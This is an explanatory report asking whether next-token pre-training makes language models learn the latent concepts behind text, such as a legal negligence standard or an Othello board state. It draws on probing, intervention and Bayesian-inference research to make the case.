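# Does pre-training teach a language model the concepts behind its text, even when the text or the model's answers are wrong?

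## What does the claim say, and what would count as learning a concept?

A language model is a program that takes in a sequence of tokens, which are words or parts of words, and assigns a probability to every possible next token. Developers train it on a corpus, a large body of text such as books, web pages, program code and court opinions. Training adjusts the model's weights, the numbers that determine its behaviour, so that the token that actually came next would have received a slightly higher probability. This stage is called pre-training, and a model that has been through no other stage is a base model. The resulting model approximates the distribution of language given what came before, as *Six misconceptions about large language models* (Lin, 2026) describes it, and is not a table of stored completions.

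Most models that people use have also had post-training, which shapes their behaviour through further examples or rewards. One method is fine-tuning, which means training an existing model further on a smaller, chosen set of examples. Lin stresses that post-training changes the same weights that hold what the model learned earlier, so the original model does not remain intact underneath. A product then samples one continuation from the model's probabilities, using a temperature setting that controls how strongly sampling favours the likeliest continuation. The text a user sees is therefore one sample from a distribution that post-training has already changed, so it is rather indirect evidence about pre-training.

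Much of what determines a text does not appear in it. A list of chess moves leaves out the position on the board, and a verdict may leave out the legal standard behind it. Such a hidden factor is called a latent variable. A representation is a pattern in a model's internal activity that carries information about something, such as a latent variable. Researchers look for representations with a probe, a small predictor trained to read a given quantity from the internal activity. They check whether a representation affects the model's output by changing the internal activity, which is called an intervention.

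### The strong claim and its opposite

In March 2023 the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel asked Ilya Sutskever, then chief scientist of OpenAI, whether a system that learns to predict human text could ever surpass humans. Sutskever replied that to predict the next token well is to "understand the underlying reality that led to the creation of that token". He granted that the model learns statistics, but argued that to compress the statistics of text it has to learn what produces them, including the thoughts, feelings and ideas of the people who write it. He concluded that a good enough model could extrapolate how a person wiser than anyone in the corpus would behave.

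The claim depends heavily on what "well" means, and Sutskever didn't specify how well a model must predict. A model that predicted every token as well as possible might have to track whatever produced the text, and there is a formal argument that it would. But real models fall short of that limit, and the claim is only interesting if it holds for them too.

Bender, Gebru and colleagues (2021) argued nearly the opposite in *On the Dangers of Stochastic Parrots*. In their account, a language pairs forms with meanings, and a language model has no access to meaning because its training data contain only the forms. It produces text without any intention to communicate or any model of the world or the reader. It strings together forms from its training data using "probabilistic information about how they combine", and readers supply the coherence they find in the result. The paper also cited experiments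 in which researchers removed accidental cues from language-understanding tests and found that the models of the time had relied on them. Lin notes that "stochastic parrot" began as shorthand for a broader critique of scale, data sources and social harm, and only later became a general theory of what these models are.

The hardened version is that a language model just counts words on an enormous scale. Beckmann and Queloz (2025), in *Mechanistic Indicators of Understanding in Large Language Models*, illustrate it with the phrase "The best pet is a". On this view, the model has only tallied how often "dog" and "cat" follow. They reject this as a general account, though they accept that models memorise passages and exploit shallow correlations as well as anything more sophisticated they do. They also observe that the training objective reveals little about how a model meets it. This is a problem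 both for Bender and colleagues, who infer from the training data that a model has no world model, and for Sutskever, who infers from good prediction that it has one, since neither argument requires looking inside the model.

Part of the disagreement is about what words mean, and experiments can't settle that part. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026), an overview of the risks of describing models in human terms, points out that the parrot argument works only if meaning consists in reference to things outside language. On a rival theory, conceptual role semantics, a concept gets its content from its role in inference, and a model trained on text alone might acquire some of that content. The meaning of "understanding" is also disputed. According to *Understanding Large Language Models* (2026), a survey of that debate, a machine can have it on some accounts and lack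 it on others. Whether a model tracks a particular latent variable is a narrower question that researchers can test. In the rest of this report, "concept" therefore means only a latent variable that the model represents, uses in its predictions and can apply to new tasks.

### Two meanings of "regardless of accuracy"

The claim that pre-training teaches the concepts behind a text regardless of accuracy goes beyond Sutskever's. "Regardless of accuracy" could mean even when the training text contains errors, or even when what the trained model writes does.

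A hypothetical corpus contains 1,000 court opinions in negligence cases. Under a simplified legal standard, a defendant is liable if he failed to take reasonable care and that failure caused the harm. Each opinion sets out facts and reasons and ends with a verdict. In 100 of the opinions, the verdict is wrong by that standard, perhaps because the judge misread the evidence or favoured a local employer.

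On one reading, the question is whether a model trained on these opinions still learns the standard even though 100 recorded outcomes contradict it. To find out, a researcher has to train models on different versions of the corpus, because however closely she inspects a single model, she has nothing to compare it with. She could train one model on the opinions as they stand, another on the same opinions with the verdicts corrected, and a third on a version in which all 100 errors favour employers, and then compare what the three have learned about reasonable care.

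The other reading concerns the model's outputs. Suppose every verdict in the corpus is right, but when a lawyer describes a new accident to the trained model, it writes the wrong verdict. Does that show that the model never learned the standard? The corpus has no errors to remove, so the useful evidence comes from testing the trained model: whether it answers correctly when the lawyer rewords the question, how often it gives the right verdict over repeated samples, whether the base model does better than the post-trained one, and what a probe detects in the model's internal activity while it gets the case wrong.

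Answering one question does not settle the other. A model might learn the standard from a flawed corpus and then misapply it to a complicated accident. Or it might learn from the employer-friendly corpus that employers usually win, and still answer correctly in every case where the employer was careful.

"Accuracy" is also ambiguous here. When a judge reached the wrong verdict, a model that predicts that verdict is accurate about the text but inaccurate about the law. Pre-training scores only how well the model predicts the text, so in those 100 cases a model that put most of its probability on the legally correct verdict would score worse. Any proposal to train models on legal text has to distinguish these two kinds of accuracy.

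### Four tests of rising strength

"The model learned the standard" could mean several things, some much easier to establish than others. Four tests, from weakest to strongest:

1. The model predicts the text, including documents that were not in its training corpus.
2. It represents the latent variable.
3. Its predictions depend on that representation.
4. It applies the concept to new tasks.

Accurate prediction alone is weak evidence that a model has learned a concept. Li, Viégas and Wattenberg (2025), in *What Does it Mean for a Neural Network to Learn a "World Model"?*, point out that a program could predict every board position in tic-tac-toe by looking up the sequence of moves in a table. The program would never make a mistake, but it would be odd to say it had a model of the game. Court opinions are too varied for a complete table, but a model could still predict many verdicts from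 the judge's name, or from the tone of the paragraph just before the ruling, without any representation of the concept of reasonable care in its internal activity.

For representation, Li and colleagues offer a definition that fits the court example closely. Let *w* be what happened in the world, here the accident and the trial. A process α turns it into text, α(*w*), here the opinion. The first part of the network, *f*₁, turns the text into internal activity, and the rest turns that activity into a prediction. Now let φ(*w*) be the simplified fact of interest: whether the defendant took reasonable care. The internal activity contains a world model of that fact if some simple function *g*, typically a linear probe, recovers it:

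*g*(*f*₁(α(*w*))) = φ(*w*)

Real networks satisfy this only approximately. *g* must be simple, because a complicated enough *g* could work out the answer by itself even if the network hadn't learned the concept.

Li and colleagues add that a world model counts as *learned* only if no equally simple function can read the same fact straight from the input. Counts of which words occur near which others already contain a rough linear map of geography, so finding geography inside a language model does not by itself show that the network inferred it. Similarly, if every careless defendant in the corpus is described as "reckless", a probe for carelessness may be detecting little more than that word. Li and colleagues also want the fact to be more than a restatement of the output, since a network trained to report a quantity will naturally represent it internally.

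The court example also raises the difficulty of choosing labels to train the probe. If the researcher labels each case with its recorded verdict, the probe learns to find what the judge decided. To train a probe to find what the standard requires, she needs other labels, for instance from lawyers who read the facts with the verdict removed. The 100 cases with wrong verdicts matter most, and the two sets of labels differ on those cases.

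Even a clean probe result doesn't show whether the model uses the information. *Probing Classifiers* (2021), a review of the method, notes that researchers have taken a successful probe to show several things, such as the quality of a representation or how easily one can extract information from it, but cautions that the inference is less obvious than it looks. *Language Models as Models of Language* (2024) treats a probe as setting an upper bound on the relevant information a model could use, so the model may use less of it or none.

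Interventions can test whether a model uses the information a researcher finds in it. In an example from *Does ChatGPT Have a Mind?* (2024), a researcher thinks she has found where a model stores grammatical number. She changes the stored value for "these" from plural to singular and checks whether "apple" becomes more likely than "apples" as the next word. If it does, the model was using what she found. Li and colleagues describe a 2017 network that Alec Radford and colleagues had trained only to predict the next character of Amazon reviews. One of its neurons tracked whether the review was favourable. When the researchers held that neuron at zero, the network wrote negative continuations, and when they held it at one, it wrote positive ones. The neuron explained the sentiment of the output but did not determine the next character, which also depended on other parts of the network.

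*Unit Testing for Concepts in Neural Networks* (2022) turned philosophical criteria for concepts into experiments. The models it examined met several of the criteria but failed those to do with causality. Larger models have since given better results. Beckmann and Queloz describe work from 2024 on Claude 3 Sonnet, in which researchers found a pattern of activity that responded to the Golden Gate Bridge across languages and in images. When they forced the pattern to ten times its normal maximum and asked the model about its physical form, it answered that it was the bridge. This is strong evidence that the pattern affects the output, but weaker evidence about how the model uses the pattern at ordinary strength.

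Interventions can also help interpret wrong answers. Harding (2023), in *Operationalising Representation in Natural Language Processing*, proposes three criteria for saying that a model represents a property: its activity carries information about the property, the model uses that information in its task, and the activity can in principle misrepresent the property. She imagines a model that judges "John danced waltzes across the room" to be ungrammatical because it has mistaken "waltzes" for a verb. On that explanation, the model represents parts of speech but assigned the wrong one in this sentence. A researcher could test this by changing the model's activity to represent "waltzes" as a noun and seeing whether the judgement improves. *Representation in large language models* (2025) leaves out the third criterion, on the grounds that representation and misrepresentation do not explain anything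 by themselves. Even without that criterion, an error doesn't prove that the representation is absent.

The last test, from *What Has a Foundation Model Found?* (2025), requires more than predicting familiar documents. A world model assigns each input to a state. The test gives a trained model a new task in which the right output depends only on the state, lets it adapt from a limited set of examples, and measures how it handles inputs it has not seen. For example, a shopkeeper who ignored a wet floor and a builder who ignored a loose ladder may be in the same state for negligence, because each knew of a danger and skipped an easy precaution. If the new task is to advise an insurer, a model that has the concept should apply what it learned from the shop to the building site, but one that relied on the vocabulary of shops will not.

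When Sutskever spoke to Patel again in November 2025, in *We're moving from the age of scaling to the age of research*, he still described pre-training data as the world "as projected by people onto text", but he also said that models "generalize dramatically worse than people". He did not withdraw the 2023 claim, but if models generalise that badly, some of what pre-training teaches them may pass the earlier tests and fail this one.

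Passing the test also doesn't show that a model can learn new concepts. In *Map Users and Mapmakers*, Wu (2026) imagines two systems that hold the same map of six places and search it in the same way, so they give the same answer to every question about its routes. When both receive reports of a new set of connections among the places, one draws a new map while the other keeps the old one. Similarly, a model trained on the court corpus could apply reasonable care to any accident and still be unable to work out an unfamiliar legal standard from new cases. Learning a concept, in the sense used here, requires only the ability to apply it.

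None of the four tests requires the model's answers to be true. A model trained on the 1,000 opinions could represent reasonable care, rely on it in its predictions and carry it over to insurance advice. It could also have learned which judge favours local employers. Given the opening of one of that judge's opinions, it would combine the concept with the judge's bias and predict the wrong verdict while still using the concept correctly.

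## Why would predicting the next word require learning what lies behind it?

Pre-training adjusts a model's weights to reduce one number, the cross-entropy loss. At each position in the corpus, the model assigns a probability to the token that actually comes next. The loss is the negative logarithm of that probability, averaged over all positions. With natural logarithms, a probability of 1 gives a loss of 0 at that position, a probability of 0.5 gives 0.69, and a probability of 0.01 gives 4.6.

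Write *p* for the probabilities with which continuations follow texts in the corpus, and *q* for the model's probabilities. The average loss splits into two terms:

*L*(*q*) = *H*(*p*) + *D*(*p* ‖ *q*)

*H*(*p*) is the entropy of the corpus, the uncertainty about the next token that remains even when *p* is known exactly. No model can reduce it. *D*(*p* ‖ *q*), the Kullback–Leibler divergence, measures how far the model's probabilities are from those of the corpus, and is zero only when the two agree. Training can therefore lower the loss only by moving *q* towards *p*. *Generalization Bounds for Transformer-Based Next-Token Prediction in a Language Model* (Kong, Dexheimer and Schmidt-Hieber, 2026) uses the same split and treats the divergence as the model's excess error.

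Neither term depends on whether the text is true. If nothing in the 1,000 negligence opinions reveals which 100 verdicts are wrong, a model gets its lowest average loss at the verdict, 0.33, by giving the legally correct verdict probability 0.9 and the incorrect one 0.1. A model that gave the correct verdict 0.99 would be closer to the law, but its average loss would be 0.47, because its loss on each wrong verdict would be 4.6. Training would push it back towards 0.9. However, a model can consistently give the correct verdict 0.9 only if it can work out which verdict is correct, so a low loss in this example still requires learning something like the legal standard.

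### Averaging over possible sources

A reader who doesn't know who or what produced a text can still predict it well, by considering each possible source and weighting it by how probable the text so far makes it. If *z* stands for the source, the best prediction is

*p*(next | text) = Σ *p*(next | *z*, text) × *p*(*z* | text)

where the sum runs over all possible sources. The first factor is what a given source would write next, and the second is the probability of that source given the text so far.

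Suppose a text contains only the tokens "0" and "1" and comes from one of two equally likely sources. Source A produces "1" with probability 0.9 and source B with probability 0.1, independently of earlier tokens. A produces "1 1" with probability 0.81 and B with probability 0.01, so if the text starts with "1 1", the probability that it came from A is 0.81/0.82, or about 0.988. The probability that the next token is "1" is then 0.988 × 0.9 + 0.012 × 0.1, or about 0.89.

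| Text so far | Probability of source A | Probability that the next token is "1" |
|---|---|---|
| (nothing) | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| 1 | 0.9 | 0.82 |
| 1 1 | 0.988 | 0.89 |
| 1 1 0 | 0.9 | 0.82 |
| 0 0 | 0.012 | 0.11 |

Every "1" multiplies the odds in favour of A by 9, and every "0" divides them by 9. So the order of the tokens doesn't matter, and the history reduces to one number, *d*, the count of "1"s so far minus the count of "0"s, which makes the odds 9 to the power *d*.

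The predicted probability never rises above 0.9, however long the text gets. Even if "1" is the right answer and A is a careful writer, the best predictor assigns a probability of 0.1 to A making a mistake. Low-temperature sampling, which favours the most likely token, would keep most of those mistakes out of the generated text.

### The argument from compression

A predictor could make identical predictions without keeping a running number like *d*, by using a table that lists the right probability for every possible history. But each additional token doubles the size of the table. Histories of 20 tokens need over a million rows, and histories of 30 need over a billion, while *d* takes only 21 values at length 20. A table learned from training would also have no entry for a history that never came up there, whereas *d* is easy to compute for any history.

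The argument from compression is that a model has a fixed number of weights and sees a limited amount of text, so if it predicts well on text it has never seen, it can't be using a table of sequences and must have found something more compact. The argument is much stronger for real vocabularies, which Kong and colleagues put at 30,000 to 100,000 tokens for a large model. With *W* tokens in the vocabulary, a document of length *T* contains any given sequence of *r* tokens *T*/*W*ʳ times on average. A table for sequences of just three tokens would have 27 trillion rows to fill, even with the smaller vocabulary. In Kong and colleagues' model of text, each document has its own hidden context that changes the probabilities, and unless those contexts share some structure, no method can beat the table, even with many documents to learn from. Real text does have structure. For example, "I am very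 glad to" and "I feel really happy to" should have similar continuations, and a model that places similar words near each other can use what it learned from one phrase to predict what follows the other.

Good prediction on new text requires some compact structure, but that structure may not correspond to anything a person would recognise as the source. In the two-source example, *d* is just a tally. A linear probe could read it straight from the input tokens, so it wouldn't count as a learned world model by the standard of Li and colleagues in the previous section. To test whether networks infer anything hidden, researchers need sources for which a tally isn't enough.

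### Inferring the source from a prompt

In *An Explanation of In-context Learning as Implicit Bayesian Inference*, Xie, Liang and colleagues (2021) used the averaging formula to explain in-context learning, a model's ability to learn a task from a few examples in its prompt without any change to its weights. Given "Albert Einstein was German", "Mahatma Gandhi was Indian" and then "Marie Curie was", GPT-3 put the highest probability on "Polish", though nobody had explicitly trained it to learn from examples.

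In their theory, each training document comes from a hidden concept θ, which governs how the text moves from one thing to the next. Wikipedia biographies, for example, tend to go from name to nationality to occupation. To predict such documents well, a model has to infer θ from the text so far. It makes the same inference from the examples in a prompt. After *n* examples, the likelihood of a wrong concept relative to the right one is exp(*n* × *r*ₙ), where *r*ₙ is the average log-likelihood ratio per example. If *r*ₙ settles at a negative value, the wrong concept's weight shrinks exponentially, leaving only the right one. Likewise, in the two-source example, a typical token multiplies the odds in favour of A by about 5.8 when A is writing.

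Prompts don't look like ordinary documents. A biography never jumps from "German" to "Mahatma Gandhi", as a prompt made of separate examples can. Xie and colleagues prove that the inference still succeeds as long as each example provides more information about the concept than the odd format removes.

The theorem assumes that the model fits the distribution of the corpus exactly and that the concept behind the prompt is among those in the corpus. It therefore describes a perfect predictor, and whether training produces anything close to one is an empirical question. In experiments on a small synthetic corpus, transformers (the type of network behind current language models) and an older type of network both learned in context, and the hidden concepts in the corpus were crucial to this.

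For large models trained on real text, the evidence is mixed. *The Mystery of In-Context Learning* (2023), a survey, lists several later accounts along similar Bayesian lines, including one that treats in-context learning as a kind of topic modelling. *AutoElicit* (2024), a paper on using language models to supply prior estimates for statistical models, cites work that finds in-context learning consistent with Bayesian updating. It also cites evidence that language models violate the martingale property, which requires that predictions not drift on average as data come in. In the two-source example, the probability of "1" starts at 0.5 and moves to 0.82 or 0.18 after one token, each equally likely, so the average is still 0.5. A model whose predictions drift isn't doing exact Bayesian inference, but it may still be doing something similar.

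### Belief states inside transformers

A more demanding kind of source changes its state as it writes. A hidden Markov model has a few hidden states, moves between them at random and emits a token with each move. An observer who knows the rules but can't see the current state can keep a probability for each state, called a belief state, and update it with every token *x*:

η′ = η*T*⁽ˣ⁾ / (η*T*⁽ˣ⁾**1**)

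Here η is the row of current probabilities, *T*⁽ˣ⁾ is a table giving the probability of moving from each state to every state, including itself, while emitting *x*, and **1** is a column of ones used to make the new probabilities add up to 1. The two-source example is the case where the source never changes.

Shai, Marzen and colleagues (2024), in *Transformers Represent Belief State Geometry in their Residual Stream*, looked for these belief states inside small transformers. They cite Sutskever's claim about understanding the underlying reality as an intuition that is "natural, but not formal", which their theory tries to formalise. One of their sources has three hidden states, and the beliefs an ideal observer could hold about it form a fractal pattern inside a triangle. They trained a transformer only on sequences from this source, then fitted a linear map from its internal activity to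 the ideal observer's beliefs. The map recovered the fractal, which had emerged gradually during training. The pattern still appeared when they fitted the map on 20% of the inputs and checked it on the rest, but it collapsed when they shuffled which belief belonged to which input.

This slightly complicates the compression argument. The source has only three states, but an observer may need to distinguish infinitely many beliefs about which state it is in. Shai and colleagues note that predicting text typically takes much more machinery than generating it. So even a learner that had found the shortest description of the source would still need a way to infer the source's current state from the text so far.

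Their second experiment used a source that emits two random bits and then a third bit, which is "1" if the first two differ and "0" otherwise. Remembering the first bit doesn't help predict the second, but it does help predict the third. An ideal observer of this source has 36 belief states, many of which lead to the same next-token prediction. A transformer that kept only what it needed for the next token would represent those states similarly. In the trained network's activity, distances between the 36 states closely followed distances between the true beliefs (*R*² = 0.95) and only weakly followed distances between next-token predictions (*R*² = 0.31). The information was spread across layers, and the final layer alone did not represent it well.

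Two histories that lead to the same prediction now may require different predictions later, so a predictor that merges them will eventually lose accuracy. An earlier theorem shows that a recurrent network, which carries all its information about the past forward in one internal state, must keep everything relevant to the entire future to predict the next token as well as possible. This is the best formal version of Sutskever's claim. Shai and colleagues concede that this requirement is much less obvious for transformers, presumably because a transformer can look back at earlier tokens and doesn't have to carry everything forward.

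The sources in these experiments had three to five states and used two or three different tokens. For natural language, the belief states would have far more dimensions than a transformer's internal activity, so the transformer could hold them only in compressed form, and nobody knows in advance what the compression would discard. By the four tests in the previous section, the experiments are good evidence of representation, but they included no interventions, so they don't establish that the predictions depend on it.

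### Features that don't help with the next word

A model reading a negligence case may learn that the shopkeeper knew about the wet floor. This fact may not help it predict the next few words, but it matters a great deal for predicting the verdict several pages later. How does training on next-token prediction lead the model to register the fact when it reads it?

*Understanding the Emergence of Seemingly Useless Features in Next-Token Predictors* (Rofin, Naghiyev and Hahn, 2026) traces this to three ways the loss changes a transformer's weights. In direct learning, the change comes from the error on the very next token. In pre-caching, it comes from errors further on. A transformer uses a mechanism called attention to draw on its activity at earlier positions, so an error at the verdict also changes the weights that produced the activity at the wet floor. In circuit sharing, a feature that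 is useful in one place also tends to show up where it isn't, because a transformer uses the same weights at every position.

They tested the role of pre-caching by blocking it. In one artificial task, the first half of each sequence is random, and the second half consists of whichever tokens most often followed the token "A" in the first half. To do well, a two-layer model has to mark the tokens that come after an "A" as it reads the random half, although this is no help in predicting random tokens. Models trained without pre-caching never learned the task. On simple children's stories, blocking pre-caching raised the loss from 2.53 to 3.29, but probes for parts of speech and grammatical roles worked about as well as before. So simple grammar seems to come from predicting the next token, and pre-caching matters for longer-range properties of the text. (The same account explains why a model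 trained on board-game moves represents squares that have no bearing on the next legal move, though less well than squares that do.)

Retraining a large model in this way would be too expensive, so Rofin and colleagues suppressed one feature at a time in Gemma 2, a Google model, and compared the effect on the next token with the effect on later ones. Features that mainly affected the next token, or mainly affected later ones, were more likely than others to concern code or formal structure. The features with the largest effect on later tokens were not the ones that best predicted those tokens in advance. They take this as evidence that models don't deliberately plan ahead, and that nearby predictions draw on similar features.

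In the shopkeeper example, training can therefore build the representation of reasonable care early, but the training signal is weaker than for features with an immediate use. A researcher who probes for reasonable care partway through the facts might find a poorer representation than the model has by the time it reaches the reasoning.

### What good prediction guarantees for other tasks

In its last step, a language model multiplies a vector for the context, Θ(*X*), by a vector for each token, *E*ᵥ, and gives the highest probabilities to the tokens with the highest products. Wang (2026) proves in *Learning Representations through Token Prediction* that, if the predictions are accurate and some regularity conditions hold, the distance between two token vectors reflects how different the tokens' contexts are. Two words that occur in exactly the same contexts then get the same vector.

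The guarantee weakens for rare words, which include many technical terms. Its error term is √(ε/*p*), where ε is the model's remaining divergence from the corpus and *p* is the frequency of the rarer word. If a word's frequency is below ε, the error term exceeds 1. The measure of difference between contexts never exceeds 1, so the guarantee is trivially true for that word.

Wang also argues that a pre-trained model that predicts accurately puts nearly all its probability on plausible continuations, so post-training only has to choose among those. With *k* plausible tokens out of a vocabulary of *d*, the worst-case shortfall from the best choice grows with log *k* rather than log *d*. For 20 plausible tokens out of 50,000, the logarithm is 3.0 instead of 10.8. But a token counts as plausible here if it has any probability of following the text in the corpus. If a tenth of verdicts in cases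 like this one are wrong, the wrong verdict is also plausible, and any preference for the right one has to come from the reward used in post-training.

A third guarantee, for linear probes, depends heavily on its assumptions. Wang splits the probe's excess error into a part that comes from having few labelled examples and a part inherited from pre-training. The inherited part is small if the model's representations of contexts allow a linear score to tell the classes apart. We can't tell from the theorem alone, without experiments, whether a model trained on court opinions meets this condition for reasonable care.

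### Same predictions, different mechanisms

All of this theory starts from the predictions, but many internal mechanisms can produce the same predictions. Some of the differences between them are harmless. Wang points out that multiplying every context vector by an invertible matrix and making the compensating change to every token vector leaves all the probabilities the same. A linear probe would work equally well on either version, although the distances between vectors would differ.

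Shai and colleagues note that infinitely many hidden Markov models can generate the same sequences, and they expect transformers to represent the beliefs that belong to the smallest one. They also mention a hand-built transformer that perfectly solves the task with the two random bits without representing the beliefs linearly. So the linear patterns they found reflect what training tends to produce and don't follow from optimal prediction alone. Similarly, in Xie and colleagues' experiments, larger models learned better from examples in the prompt than smaller ones with the same pre-training loss, so the loss evidently didn't capture something important about what the models had learned.

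Limited data also weaken the argument, though not evenly. In the analysis by Kong and colleagues, more training documents help a model learn whatever all documents share, such as how legal prose works. The error in learning what is peculiar to one document shrinks only as that document gets longer. (They assume that training finds the best weights for the training documents, and they don't offer their simplified model of text as a realistic one.)

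Limited capacity may be the bigger problem for learning concepts. Suppose a court opinion has 5,000 tokens, and knowing the concept of reasonable care raises a model's accuracy in predicting the verdict from 50% to 90%. The expected loss on that token falls from 0.69 to 0.33, which saves only about 0.00007 per token over the whole opinion. The real saving would be larger, because the concept should also help predict the judge's reasoning. Still, a small model might reduce its loss more by learning the judge's favourite phrases. Sutskever's argument works best for concepts that affect a lot of text. A model could reach a low average loss long before it learns a concept that decides only a few tokens.

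### The octopus and its critics

The most radical objection is that no amount of text gives a model access to meaning, which is the premise behind the stochastic-parrot argument. *Climbing towards NLU* (Bender and Koller, 2020) had already argued that a system trained only on form has "a priori no way to learn meaning". *A Philosophical Introduction to Language Models* (2024) explains that Bender and Koller use "meaning" for the relation between expressions and the communicative intentions behind them.

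In their best-known thought experiment, an octopus at the bottom of the sea taps a cable and listens to two people on land talk to each other. The question is whether it could learn to take the place of one of them without ever having seen anything on land. It might manage small talk, which follows patterns. But if the other person needed help with a physical object, a good reply would depend on how such objects behave, and the octopus has never encountered one.

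*Provable Limitations of Acquiring Meaning from Ungrounded Form* (Merrill, Goldberg and colleagues, 2021) formalizes a related argument about program code. Code often contains assertions, such as "assert x == 3", which programmers write because they expect them to hold, so assertions carry indirect information about what code means. Merrill and colleagues imagine a learner that can query whether any two expressions have the same value in a given context and always gets a correct answer. If every expression has the same value wherever it appears, the learner can work out which expressions are equivalent. For each expression, it goes through all possible strings in a fixed order and stops at the first one with the same value. Two expressions are equivalent exactly when their searches stop at the same string.

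If values can change with context, this can fail. Their counterexample is a family of programs that check whether a number *n* is less than a secret number *M*, which may be infinite. The learner must determine whether the check is true for every *n*. If it has asked about every *n* up to a million and the check was true each time, *M* could be infinite or a million and one. No finite number of questions can rule out a finite *M* larger than every number tested.

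This limit is real but narrow. It applies when the learner must know every context exactly, with no mistakes, and a person who had only the same answers couldn't do it either. If the learner knows that *n* will stay below some bound, it needs only a few questions. Merrill and colleagues don't claim to have proved anything about natural language, though they suspect it is harder than code, and they leave a probabilistic version of the problem open. Their positive result is at least as interesting for a corpus with doubtful outcomes. It relies on answers that are always true, whereas the court corpus gives a false answer in one case out of ten.

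Some researchers responding to Bender and Koller question whether meaning needs a link to the world. Piantadosi and Hill (2022), in *Meaning without Reference in Large Language Models*, defend conceptual role semantics, which ties meaning to inference. This view seems more convincing for "negligence" than for "coconut". Potts, Icard and colleagues are more cautious in their chapter of *On the Opportunities and Risks of Foundation Models* (2021). They think it far from obvious that such models could ever achieve understanding, but know of no definitive reason why they couldn't.

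In *Entailment Semantics Can Be Extracted from an Ideal Language Model*, Merrill, Warstadt and Linzen (2022) prove that entailment between sentences could be recovered from a model that had learned the distribution of text perfectly, assuming that writers try to be truthful and informative. People tend not to say what they have already implied. For example, after "the shopkeeper mopped the whole floor", few writers would add "the shopkeeper mopped some of the floor". The probability that one sentence follows another is therefore evidence about whether the first entails the second.

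Under the narrower notion of a concept used here, the octopus could learn more than the thought experiment suggests. It could learn to track whether the two speakers are quarrelling, or which of them is more careful, because those things affect what they say. It can't learn anything that makes no difference to their messages. Similarly, if every careless defendant in the court corpus had also broken a written safety rule, and no judge discussed the difference, a model could not tell from the opinions whether liability depended on care or on the rule.

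## Do models represent the state behind the text they were trained on?

To find out what trained networks track, researchers have to look inside them. This is easiest when the researchers know the true value of the latent variable at every point in the text. Board games are convenient because a list of moves determines the position on the board.

### Training and checking a probe

After each layer, a transformer holds a list of numbers for every token it has read. In the small game-playing models below, each list has 512 numbers. To test whether these numbers reveal what is on a particular square of a chessboard, a researcher runs the model on thousands of games, saves the 512 numbers at each move, and labels each list with the square's true contents. There are 13 possibilities, because the square is either empty or holds one of six kinds of piece in either colour. She then trains a linear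 probe, which scores each possibility using a weighted sum of the 512 numbers. She adjusts the probe's 6,656 weights until the right possibility tends to get the highest score, while keeping the model's own weights fixed. Finally, she measures the probe's accuracy on new games.

A high score may be very weak evidence of learning, because even a network with random weights preserves some information about the moves. The researcher should therefore also train the same probe on an untrained copy of the model. Only the improvement over the untrained copy's score can reflect what the model learned.

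Even a simple probe may do some of the work itself. *Designing and Contextualising Probes for African Languages* (2025) gives the example of a probe for parts of speech that simply learns that "walk" is a verb. The model's activity then only has to identify the word. Hewitt and Liang (2019), in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, compare probes to craftspeople, whose results depend on their own skill as well as on their materials. To measure the probe's own contribution, they give every word in the vocabulary a random part of speech, label each occurrence accordingly, and train a second probe on the random labels. The difference between the two scores is the probe's selectivity:

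selectivity = accuracy on the real task − accuracy on the control task

*Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a survey of methods for studying how models work internally, explains that when selectivity is low, we can't tell whether the probe relied on spurious features.

Control tasks can mislead too. In *Probing via Prompting* (2022), one probe scored 74% on random part-of-speech labels, only about 20 points below its score on the real ones, although the paper's other tests suggested it was the most selective probe. It probably scored well on random labels because a good model keeps track of which word it is reading, which helps with both kinds of label.

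The control also has to match the shortcut a probe might take. *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026) trained probes to tell which internal states from a model's step-by-step reasoning would succeed when patched into another run. States from early in the reasoning succeed more often, so a probe could do well from a state's position alone. The researchers therefore trained control probes on labels shuffled among states at the same position. The real probes scored higher than the controls by an average of 0.28 for Llama 3.1 8B and 0.26 for Qwen 2.5 7B, on a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. A similar control for the court corpus would shuffle the labels for reasonable care among opinions by the same judge, because a probe that had only learned to recognise judges would do just as well on the shuffled labels.

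None of these controls can establish that the model uses what the probe finds. That takes an intervention.

### Othello-GPT

In Othello, two players take turns placing discs on a 64-square board. Each new disc must trap a line of the opponent's discs between itself and another disc of the player's colour, and the trapped discs change colour. A disc can change colour several times in a game, so the list of moves doesn't directly show its current colour.

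In *Emergent World Representations*, Li, Hopkins and colleagues (2022) trained a transformer called Othello-GPT to predict the next move in a game of Othello from the earlier ones. (Three of them, Li, Viégas and Wattenberg, later wrote the definition of a world model in the first section.) Each token named a square, and the network got no information about the board, the colours or the rules. One version was trained on 20 million games of random legal moves, and another on about 112,000 human championship games.

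On new games, the top prediction of the Othello-GPT version trained on random games was illegal only 0.01% of the time, compared with 5.17% for the version trained on championship games and 93.29% for an untrained network. To check for memorisation, the researchers chose one of the four possible opening squares and trained another network without the games that began there, a quarter of all possible games. That network still made illegal predictions only 0.02% of the time, so Othello-GPT can't be predicting legal moves by looking up memorised games.

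Li and colleagues then trained linear probes, and slightly more powerful nonlinear ones, to classify each square as black, white or empty. The table gives the lowest error rate across all layers.

| Network | Linear probe | Nonlinear probe |
|---|---|---|
| Untrained | 26.7% | 25.4% |
| Trained on championship games | 23.6% | 9.4% |
| Trained on random games | 20.4% | 1.7% |

The nonlinear probe did little better than the linear one on the untrained network, so its extra power wasn't enough to reconstruct the board from scrambled information about the moves. On the trained networks, the nonlinear probe did much better than the linear one.

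To intervene, Li and colleagues picked a square, such as one with a white disc, and adjusted the network's activity until the probe reported a black disc there. They repeated the adjustment through the later layers, because those layers would otherwise bring back information about the original board from earlier moves. Changing one disc changes which moves are legal. If *N* moves were legal on the altered board, they took the network's *N* most likely moves and counted how many were illegal and how many legal moves were missing. Over 1,000 cases, the altered network averaged 0.12 errors, while its original predictions, scored against the altered board, averaged 2.68. In another 1,000 cases, the altered board was one that no legal game can produce, and the averages were 0.06 and 2.59. Recall from training can't easily explain success on such boards. The experiment therefore showed that the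 network represents the board and that its predictions depend on that representation.

Because the probe had to be nonlinear, it might have been computing some of the board state itself rather than reading it from the model. Nanda, Lee and Wattenberg (2023), in *Emergent Linear Representations in World Models of Self-Supervised Sequence Models*, removed most of this doubt by changing the labels. Linear probes for "black", "white" and "empty" never got above 75% accuracy, but linear probes for "mine", "yours" and "empty", from the current player's point of view, reached 99.6%. Guessing each square's most common state at each point in the game would score about 62%.

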